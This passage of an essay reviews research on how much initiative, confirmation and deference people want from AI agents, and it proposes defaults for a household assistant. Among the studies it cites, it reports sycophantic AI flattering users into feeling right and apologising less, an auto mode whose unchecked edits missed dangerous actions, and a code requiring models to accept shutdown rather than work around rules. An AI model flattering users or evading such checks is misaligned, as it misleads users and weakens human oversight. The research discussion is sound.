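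Undo reduces the loss from a mistake instead of helping people notice it beforehand. If the traveller can cancel a wrong ticket for $20 instead of losing $500, a 2% chance of error costs her only $0.40 on average, so asking her first wouldn't be worth a $1 interruption even if she caught every mistake. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted more than a cancel button. They suggested showing the agent's choices as a branching tree, so that they could return to one and send the agent down another path without starting again.

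But people can only undo a mistake if they notice it, and a payment or a message may be impossible to take back. Auto mode lets Claude edit files within a project without checking each edit, on the grounds that programmers can review the changes later and restore earlier versions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that these unchecked edits were a major reason auto mode missed dangerous actions.

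## How far people differ, and whether one default can suit them

The traveller with the cancelled flight may want her agent to pause before paying, while her brother would rather his agent bought the ticket and told him afterwards. A single default won't suit both of them. A company could instead set a different default for each task, let each user choose one level of autonomy for everything, or try to learn what each user wants for each task. The best choice depends on whether preferences differ mostly between tasks or mostly between people.

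### People or tasks

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft. For two or three areas of their work, the developers wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next few years and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models placed the answers on a five-level scale, from no AI to full automation. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their ratings closely matched the models' ratings.

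The median answer was the middle level, where AI produces the work but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. In 10% of answers, developers would let AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they would let it act alone.

The kind of work, how developers saw it, and traits such as their experience with AI together explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they wanted. When the statistical model also included each developer's general leaning towards more or less autonomy, it explained 49%. Most of the explained variation therefore came from differences between developers that the survey's other questions didn't capture.

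Some of that leaning may only reflect how people word their answers. A developer who adds "with my review" to every answer will look cautious about everything. The model also used only five broad areas of work, so it couldn't detect differences within an area, such as between fixing bugs and making a program faster, which both count as development.

In the car survey by Zepf and colleagues, functions and drivers each accounted for 20% of the variation. Drivers' general leanings therefore account for a quarter of the variation that remains after setting aside differences between functions, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 between a driver's answers about two different functions. The equivalent correlation for the Microsoft developers is about 0.45. If assistants are similar, knowing that someone lets an agent book flights would help a designer predict, though not very accurately,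 whether they would let it send emails.

The same figures give a rough idea of how badly a single default would fit. Giving each in-car function its own default would leave 80% of the variation in what drivers want. The typical gap between a default and a driver's preference shrinks with the square root of that share, so it would be only about 11% smaller than with one default for everything. Also adjusting for each driver's general leaning would make the gap about 23% smaller than with a single default.

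### Age, gender and education

These differences might be predictable from who people are. The table shows the percentages for some groups of American adults who answered Pew's two questions in June 2025, as reported by Kennedy and colleagues.

| Group | Would let AI help a lot | Would not let AI help at all | Want more control | Comfortable with their control | Not sure about control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
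| Men | 16 | 22 | 62 | 19 | 19 |
| Women | 10 | 31 | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| Aged 18–29 | 17 | 23 | 59 | 29 | 12 |
| Aged 65 and over | 6 | 36 | 59 | 7 | 32 |
| High school or less | 9 | 36 | 51 | 17 | 31 |
| Postgraduate degree | 20 | 14 | 69 | 15 | 16 |
| Republican or leaning so | 12 | 28 | 61 | 17 | 21 |
| Democratic or leaning so | 13 | 24 | 63 | 17 | 19 |

People with postgraduate degrees are the most eager for help and also the most likely to want more control. That makes it hard to place everyone on a single scale from enthusiastic to cautious.

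In both the youngest and oldest groups, 59% wanted more control, but nearly a third of those aged 65 and over weren't sure. Among people who gave a definite answer, about two thirds of the youngest group and nine in ten of the oldest wanted more control. Older adults were also more likely to say they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives (74%, compared with 42% of adults under 30).

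These gaps are real, but they are weak predictors of what an individual wants. Women are nine percentage points more likely than men to refuse all help, yet by a rough calculation gender explains only about 1% of the variation in who refuses. The groups also overlap, and the table can't separate the effect of age from that of education.

### Attitudes and experience

The evidence is mixed on whether attitudes are a better guide than age or gender to how much autonomy people want from AI. Among the Microsoft developers, an increase of one standard deviation in AI experience went with 29% higher odds of letting AI decide without their sign-off, and the same increase in risk tolerance went with 46% higher odds. Neither years spent building software nor enthusiasm for new technology made a clear difference.

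By contrast, Wheeler and colleagues found that people's general attitude to AI, knowledge of it, familiarity with chatbots and frequency of use did not predict how much they wanted to delegate. However, their model adjusted for trust, which could hide an effect of attitude, as it could for privacy. Choudhuri and colleagues did not include trust in their model, which may be why they found that experience mattered.

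The sample also made any effect of attitude hard to detect. Everyone in it had used AI before, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable, and over half used a chatbot daily or more. It probably included too few sceptics to show what they want. The estimate for attitude is compatible with a difference of up to 0.4 points on the 0-to-4 scale between people with very negative and very positive views of AI, so I wouldn't conclude from this null result that attitudes are irrelevant.

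### Countries and cultures

EY, a consultancy with an interest in companies adopting AI, sorts the 23 markets in its 2026 survey into three groups. In "pioneer" markets, 24% of people had let AI act for them in the past six months, compared with 13% in "transitional" markets and 11% in "lagging" ones. Lower AI use in lagging markets explains only part of the gap, since among AI users alone the shares would be roughly 26% in pioneer markets and 14% in lagging ones.

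EY describes pioneer markets as places where AI use is broader and more frequent, so some of the gap comes from how it grouped the markets. The survey's examples also include self-driving taxis and agents that buy things, which people can only use where companies offer them. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people use the AI available to them than of what they would choose.

The Collective Intelligence Project also found regional patterns, mostly in whom people trust. Participants in Asia had more trust in AI companies and less in government, while those in Europe showed the opposite pattern. Those in Africa and the Middle East had moderate trust in AI and strongly wanted human oversight. The summary gives no regional figures for the preference for an AI that asks permission, so we can't tell whether a majority holds it in every region.

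*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of culture. It compared European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people, starting from a distinction in cultural psychology between two views of the self. In the independent view, a person is a separate individual who acts on the surroundings. In the interdependent view, a person is connected to the surroundings and shaped by them. A pilot survey checked that the groups differed in how much influence they ideally wanted their environment to have over people. The main survey then asked participants to imagine their ideal AI.

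Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to feel connected to it, than European Americans did. European Americans wanted AI with little autonomy or spontaneity and no emotions. African Americans' answers partly resembled those of both groups. Ge and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and stress that people within each group vary a good deal. Preferences about an ideal future AI also may not apply to specific tasks. Someone who wants an AI with some spontaneity may still want to see the fare before it books a flight.

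Pew found that White Americans were more likely than Black Americans to want more control over AI (66% compared with 51%). But they were also more likely to feel they had little or no control (63% compared with 45%), which could explain the gap even if both groups have the same ideal level of control.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that direct cross-cultural studies of the subject are scarce, and cites research in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI while national culture was secondary. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) examined how humanlike people in ten countries find AI. The countries fell into two clusters, but the link with cultural distance from the United States was not statistically significant. Seeing an AI as humanlike is also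 different from wanting it to act alone.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China repeatedly chose between two AI systems with different traits. Researchers could use the same design to measure how much speed people in each country would give up for an agent that asks before acting.

### Older and disabled people

For some people, the alternative to an agent is help from another person. Suppose a blind man can't use an airline's website and asks his neighbour to book his flights. An agent that does the whole booking may make him more independent, even though it makes more of the decisions than one that stops at every page. He might also prefer using an agent to letting his neighbour see his bank details.

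Confirmation requests could also be a bigger burden for him. If someone operates a computer with a single switch or by eye movement, each "yes" might take a minute instead of a second. By the earlier rule, asking is then worthwhile only when the possible loss is larger. But his losses may also be larger if a wrong ticket is harder for him to notice or change.

This is an argument, not a finding, and we have little evidence to test it. Pew's breakdown has no category for disability. Its figures for people aged 65 and over suggest that they are cautious about AI, but this group includes both people who need no help and people who rely on a carer every day. The studies of particular tasks include few older people. At most one in ten of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents was 55 or over. A useful survey would ask people who currently depend on a helper which tasks they would move from that helper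 to an agent, and whether they would want the agent to check with them or with the helper.

### Learning one person's preferences

Since groups are a poor guide, an assistant might do better to learn from the individual. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built a proactive assistant that tries to do this. They sort preferences into five categories:

- **Scheduling:** when the assistant may interrupt, such as only after 6pm.
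- **Domain priorities:** what matters most, such as saving energy over convenience.
- **Autonomy:** what needs approval, such as any purchase over $50.
- **Communication style:** how brief or detailed messages should be.
- **Context:** how behaviour should change between places and situations.

The assistant first learns what people generally want. A large language model simulated a week of activities for 1,000 invented people, whose backgrounds were based on US census data. At various moments an assistant proposed something, and the simulated person accepted or objected and explained why. Xuan and colleagues used about 100,000 of these examples to train a model small enough to run on a phone.

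The assistant then adapts to its actual user without further training. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose a user rejects the message "I've moved your 9am meeting" and types "ask me before changing my calendar". The system records the activations for both texts. For each category *k*, it subtracts the average for rejected messages from the average for what the user asked for, which gives a direction *v*ₖ. When it next writes to her, it shifts its activations *h* in those directions:

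new *h* = *h* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + α₅*v*₅

Each α sets how strongly one category counts. It grows when the user keeps complaining about that category and shrinks when she stops. In principle, her autonomy setting can therefore change without affecting message length, though Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may partly cancel each other out.

In simulation, the first stage, learning about people in general, raised the share of moments at which the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent from 15% to 74%. Adapting to the individual added about ten points in unfamiliar activities, but the difference was not statistically significant.

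Thirty-four real people also took part. Shown pairs of replies, they chose the personalised one 62% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. But those replies seem to have been tailored to simulated people rather than to the participants, who may have preferred them only because they were better replies. In a second test, participants who used an adapting assistant gave it higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than those who used a fixed one. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each group had only about eleven people.

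### The trouble with simulated users

An assistant trained on simulated people may learn patterns specific to the language model that simulates them. When Xuan and colleagues replaced that model, the assistant's timing score fell from 0.88 to 0.40 with one replacement and 0.55 with another. Real users could differ from the original simulator at least as much as these replacements did.

Work was also overrepresented in the simulated lives, making up 24% of activities, compared with 6.5% for similar people in a national time-use survey. Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 improved the assistant, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 did not. The extra personas may mostly have repeated preferences already found in the first 100.

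Stereotyping is another risk, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. A language model asked to play a 70-year-old may portray her as confused by technology because people often write about 70-year-olds that way. An assistant trained on her answers could then treat all real older users as if they were confused by technology.

### Watching, asking or guessing

A designer has three main ways to fit an assistant to a new user: learn from her behaviour, ask her at the start, or guess from her demographics.

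Behaviour can reveal wishes about particular tasks that a general setting misses, but it is easy to misread. Xuan and colleagues' assistant treats an ignored suggestion as a rejection, although the traveller may have ignored it because she was going through airport security. Approvals are even easier to misread. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so an agent that learned from approvals would conclude that it didn't need to ask them. Objections and reversals are probably safer to learn from, since people rarely make them by reflex. Learning from behaviour also requires the agent to make mistakes, and in Oh and colleagues' study trust didn't fully recover after an agent overstepped.

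Asking people at the start how much autonomy they want the assistant to have avoids some of those mistakes. Judging by the correlations above, one general question would only weakly predict what a person wants for any single task. Three or four questions about specific actions, such as paying, messaging someone or deleting a file, would cover the cases where a wrong guess does the most harm. The answers may still go out of date as people gain experience.

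Guessing people's preferences from demographics needs no effort from the user, but it performs badly. If an assistant switched off its help for everyone aged 65 and over, it would be wrong about the 63% of them who told Pew they would accept at least a little. Older users who start with a cautious default would also often keep it, and the company could mistake this for evidence that older people prefer caution.

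## What the evidence implies for initiative, confirmation and deference

Even an assistant that has learned its user's preferences well will sometimes judge that she is making a mistake. If a traveller insists on a tight connection through Madrid, her assistant can book it with or without warning her first. People could therefore want an assistant to raise objections and still do as they say, so a study of one preference doesn't measure the other.

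### Whether people want to hear objections

The best evidence on objections comes from advice about quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with a model that took one of those two approaches.

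People who got the agreeable version felt 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest for real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those with the agreeable version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. But the preference was mild. In the live chats, the quality gap was 9%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, which puts the disapproving model at roughly 5 out of 7.

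It is less certain that the agreeable answers served everyone worse. Nobody else judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants may not have owed an apology, and a person who blames herself too readily might benefit from some reassurance.

The experiments also didn't test an assistant that mentions the problem and then does what the traveller asked, which she might like best. Cheng and colleagues compared only endorsement and disapproval, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. If people take an agent's silence the same way, booking the Madrid flight without comment could suggest to her that the connection is fine.

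### When people ask to be told what to do

Sometimes the assistant can't defer to the user's decision because she wants the assistant to make it. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases of this and related patterns in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate or that her value judgements and actions don't reflect her own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level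 scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Of the patterns Sharma and colleagues describe, complete scripting is the closest to an agent's work. Users asked what to say to a partner or a date, and Claude supplied the wording, sometimes with instructions on when to send it. Some users sent the messages and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since people can regret a message without telling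 Claude.

As in the experiments on quarrels, users often approved of potentially harmful conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which people seemed to have already acted against their values got one less often than average, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for regret. But a company that collects ratings before the user sends the message will miss any regret that comes afterward.

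None of this shows that users would have preferred a less directive answer, because nobody offered them one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", that is, to let the AI decide.

The researchers also tested whether training would reinforce the problem. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the researchers generated 32 answers and had a preference model pick the best of an increasing number of them. Picking from more answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. The preference model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't favour disempowering answers as users apparently did.

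### Whether defaults should follow preferences at all

If people give high ratings to answers that may harm them, a designer might reasonably ask why an assistant's defaults should follow their preferences.

One answer is that users bear the consequences. If the traveller misses her connection, she will be the one sleeping at Madrid airport, and she may know something her agent doesn't, such as that her cousin lives ten minutes away. A designer who makes the agent refuse replaces her judgement with a guess about travellers in general, which will often be wrong because people differ so much over the same task.

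Oh and colleagues found that ignoring users' preferences also damages trust. People who can't get the arrangement they want may turn to a riskier one, like the programmers who bypass permission checks altogether.

Many of these preferences may be uninformed. Few people in the national polls are likely to have used an agent, and in He and colleagues' study, most participants who couldn't edit the assistant's plans trusted the flawed ones. This is a reason to inform people rather than overrule them. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum heard the case for agents and still wanted to approve the final step. But informing people works better for general settings than for single actions, because people don't have time to study every plan an agent writes.

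Following a user's preferences can also harm other people. If an agreeable AI convinces someone that she was right to shout at her sister, the sister, who never chose the AI, goes without an apology. Deference can't be limited to choices that affect only the user, because even moving a meeting or sending a badly worded email affects somebody else, and it would be absurd for an assistant to refuse all such requests. The limit has to depend on how serious the harm is.

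The worry about skills is harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues are concerned about skills people need to see their situation accurately or act on their values. They don't consider someone disempowered for relying on GPS and forgetting how to navigate by the stars. By that test, forgetting how to fill in an expenses form does little harm, but a person who can't tell her partner what is wrong without a script has lost something important. Neither their study nor Cheng and colleagues' followed people long enough to show whether such skills decline.

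Finally, providers gain when people use their products more. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it brings users back. A company can defend this as giving people what they want. Overriding preferences can also be profitable. Anthropic reports that business customers finish more code with auto mode, which asks for approval less often. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable both when a company says it is giving users what they want and when it claims to know better than they do.

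These objections apply most strongly to treating a user's momentary approval as her preference. A thumbs-up mostly records how she felt about an answer. An instruction such as "ask me before you pay anyone" covers many future occasions, including some when being asked will annoy her. Developers can reasonably base defaults on what people choose when asked about specific actions, and give much less weight to ratings of single answers.

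On deference, this evidence favours an assistant that objects once, explains why, and then does what the user decides, unless the action would seriously harm someone. Repeating the objection could pressure the user, especially since the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial so often sided with the agent. This default is an inference from several studies, and how much people would like it is unknown.

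### What developers have written down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave, and all three bear on these questions.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. It also wants users to have "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". An assistant that follows both rules would behave much like one that warns the traveller about Madrid and then books the flight.

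In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent with incomplete instructions to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Filling in details autonomously fits how people use Claude Code, where they make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the agent. The requirement to control side effects fits the polls less well. Most people say they want to be asked before an agent spends their money, but an agent could control side effects without asking, for example by buying a refundable ticket.

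OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. As a stated policy, this addresses the worry about providers' motives. If Cheng and colleagues are right that people give better ratings to answers that serve them worse, the policy will sometimes conflict with users' ratings.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority, so other instructions to Claude are supposed to be consistent with it. The document uses "autonomy" to mean the person's autonomy, not the agent's. An unofficial *Glossary* explains the term as respecting people's right to make informed decisions about "things within their life and purview".

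That wording allows for two of the objections to following preferences. A decision may not be informed, and a message that hurts someone else may not be entirely within the sender's purview. But the principle doesn't determine when an agent should ask before acting. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, Claude Code asked before each action by default. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. The constitution seems compatible with either default, although most people in the polls would probably care a good deal which one they got.

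Microsoft released the newest document, a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for public consultation on 14 September 2026. The draft sets behavioural limits for Microsoft's in-house models and puts people first (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). It is 37 pages long and should guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

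THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, people ranked control above more complete work mainly when the user had asked for control.

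Accepting a shutdown is also largely separate from deferring to a traveller's choice of flights. An agent could stop as soon as the traveller told it to and still refuse to book the Madrid connection.

Microsoft's guidance for its product designers, *Responsible AI*, is closer to what people tell pollsters they want. It requires designers to let users "approve or reject agent actions before they happen" and to tell users when an agent is active, what triggers it, what it can access and what it may do. A product that scores too low on setting these expectations automatically fails the company's review. The disclosure rules match the wish for transparency that participants expressed in the 2024 Community Forum. Applying the approval rule to every small action may make users worse at catching dangerous ones, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had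 answered.

### Defaults for a household assistant

Suppose the traveller gives an agent access to her household's email, calendar and payment card. The table lists a possible default for each of five jobs the agent could do. She could change any of these defaults.

| Action | Initiative | Confirmation | Deference | Main support | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | Sorts unasked once she has turned it on | None, but it lists what it moved | Follows her corrections | People favour agents for repetitive, low-risk work | Moderate, but indirect |
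| Drafting a reply | Drafts routine replies quietly and waits to be asked for personal ones | None | Writes what she wants and notes a concern once | People accept background work, and some regret scripted messages | Moderate for routine mail, weak for personal mail |
| Sending it | Waits | Asks about each message until she exempts a type | Warns once, then sends | People want a pause before an agent contacts someone | Fairly firm |
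| Moving a meeting | Suggests new times when it finds a clash | Asks before it changes anything | Uses the time she picks | People delegate scheduling but dislike unapproved changes | Firm on delegation, moderate on approval |
| Paying a bill | Prepares the payment before it is due | Asks about each payment until she sets a rule | Warns once, then pays or holds | Most people want to be asked about money | Firm on the wish, weak on the protection |

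Sorting mail needs the least supervision, because the user can move a message back if she knows it was moved. If the agent files a letter from her son's school under "newsletters", she may not find it until after the school trip, so a short daily list of the messages it moved would be useful. The agent should also wait for her to turn the feature on. Participants in the 2024 Community Forum preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembers their conversations, and reading someone's mail is at least as intrusive. The support for letting an agent sort mail is indirect, because it concerns repetitive tasks in general, and people may feel differently about their inbox.

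Horvitz's rule allows an agent to write a routine draft even when the user probably won't use it, because the draft can sit in a folder until it's wanted. Oh and colleagues' finding that people nearly always accepted overnight help is consistent with this, though it comes from written scenarios.

Personal messages are different, because a finished draft may settle what the traveller says before she has worked out what she thinks. If her sister writes that she is hurt, the agent could wait for the traveller to ask for help instead of drafting an apology, and then ask what she wants her sister to understand before it suggests any wording. The evidence for treating these messages separately is thin, since regret over scripted messages was rare in Sharma and colleagues' data, and they had no comparison group of people who wrote their own.

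Drivers in Zepf and colleagues' survey wanted an assistant to have little autonomy in sending text messages, and participants in Apple's study of web agents wanted the agent to pause before contacting anyone. Both samples were small and unusual, but the findings were similar despite quite different methods. Because sending is also harder to undo, asking for confirmation first is one of the better-supported defaults.

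Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to have an agent ask for approval of every message indefinitely. When their agent had access to participants' private information, participants trusted it more if it asked only about sensitive messages than if it asked about all of them. After a user has approved several messages that only confirm a delivery time, the agent could offer to send that type without asking. The user would still decide whether to allow this, and the messages the agent continued to ask about would be the ones most worth reading.

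Deference matters most here too. If she writes an angry reply to a neighbour about a fence, the agent should point out the sentence most likely to cause trouble before sending it. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the warning could make her more willing to mend the relationship, and that she might like the agent slightly less for it. If she still wants to send the reply, the agent should send it unless it threatens violence.

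People clearly want to delegate the scheduling of meetings. In most of the open answers about scheduling in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents asked the AI to do the job. The evidence that they want to approve meetings first is less direct, because few answers in that survey mentioned approval. Oh and colleagues provide better evidence, since their participants usually preferred an agent that followed an instruction to ask before adding to a calendar. However, that finding doesn't establish whether people want the agent to ask when they haven't given such an instruction.

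The agent can still do nearly all the work before asking her. If a dentist appointment clashes with a parents' evening, it can find three free times, wait for a quiet moment and ask her to choose. If she picks the one that means a long drive in rush hour, it can mention the traffic and then book that time. An entry that involves nobody else, such as an hour set aside for the gym, is a good candidate for the first exemption from asking, because she can move it back without troubling anyone.

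The difference between what people want and what protects them is clearest with bills. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted an AI to ask before handling money, so it should ask by default, but asking protects users only if they read the request.

The rule for when asking is worthwhile suggests which bills the agent should check with her. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that she would notice 17% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. If her usual $80 electricity bill has a 1% chance of being wrong, asking saves her about 14 cents on average, much less than the $1 an interruption costs her. If a $900 invoice from a new company has a 5% chance of being wrong, asking saves about $7.65. When the agent first asks about the electricity bill, it could therefore offer to pay that company automatically up to, say, $120 a month. Yang, Patel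 and colleagues' work on household robots suggests that people can still feel in control of a system that acts alone if they have programmed it themselves.

If a user tells the agent not to pay the plumber yet, the agent should tell her about the late fee and then wait. If she approves an invoice whose bank details have changed since last month, the agent should show her the old and new account numbers before paying, since a plain "are you sure?" looks like every other confirmation request. Showing the numbers is a design suggestion that an experiment with planted errors could test.

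Most of the studies behind these defaults are about one person and one assistant, but a household has more than one person. If the plumber's bill comes out of a joint account, the traveller's approval may not be enough for her partner. The agent could let the couple set an amount above which both must approve. Until they do, it could at least send both of them the receipt.
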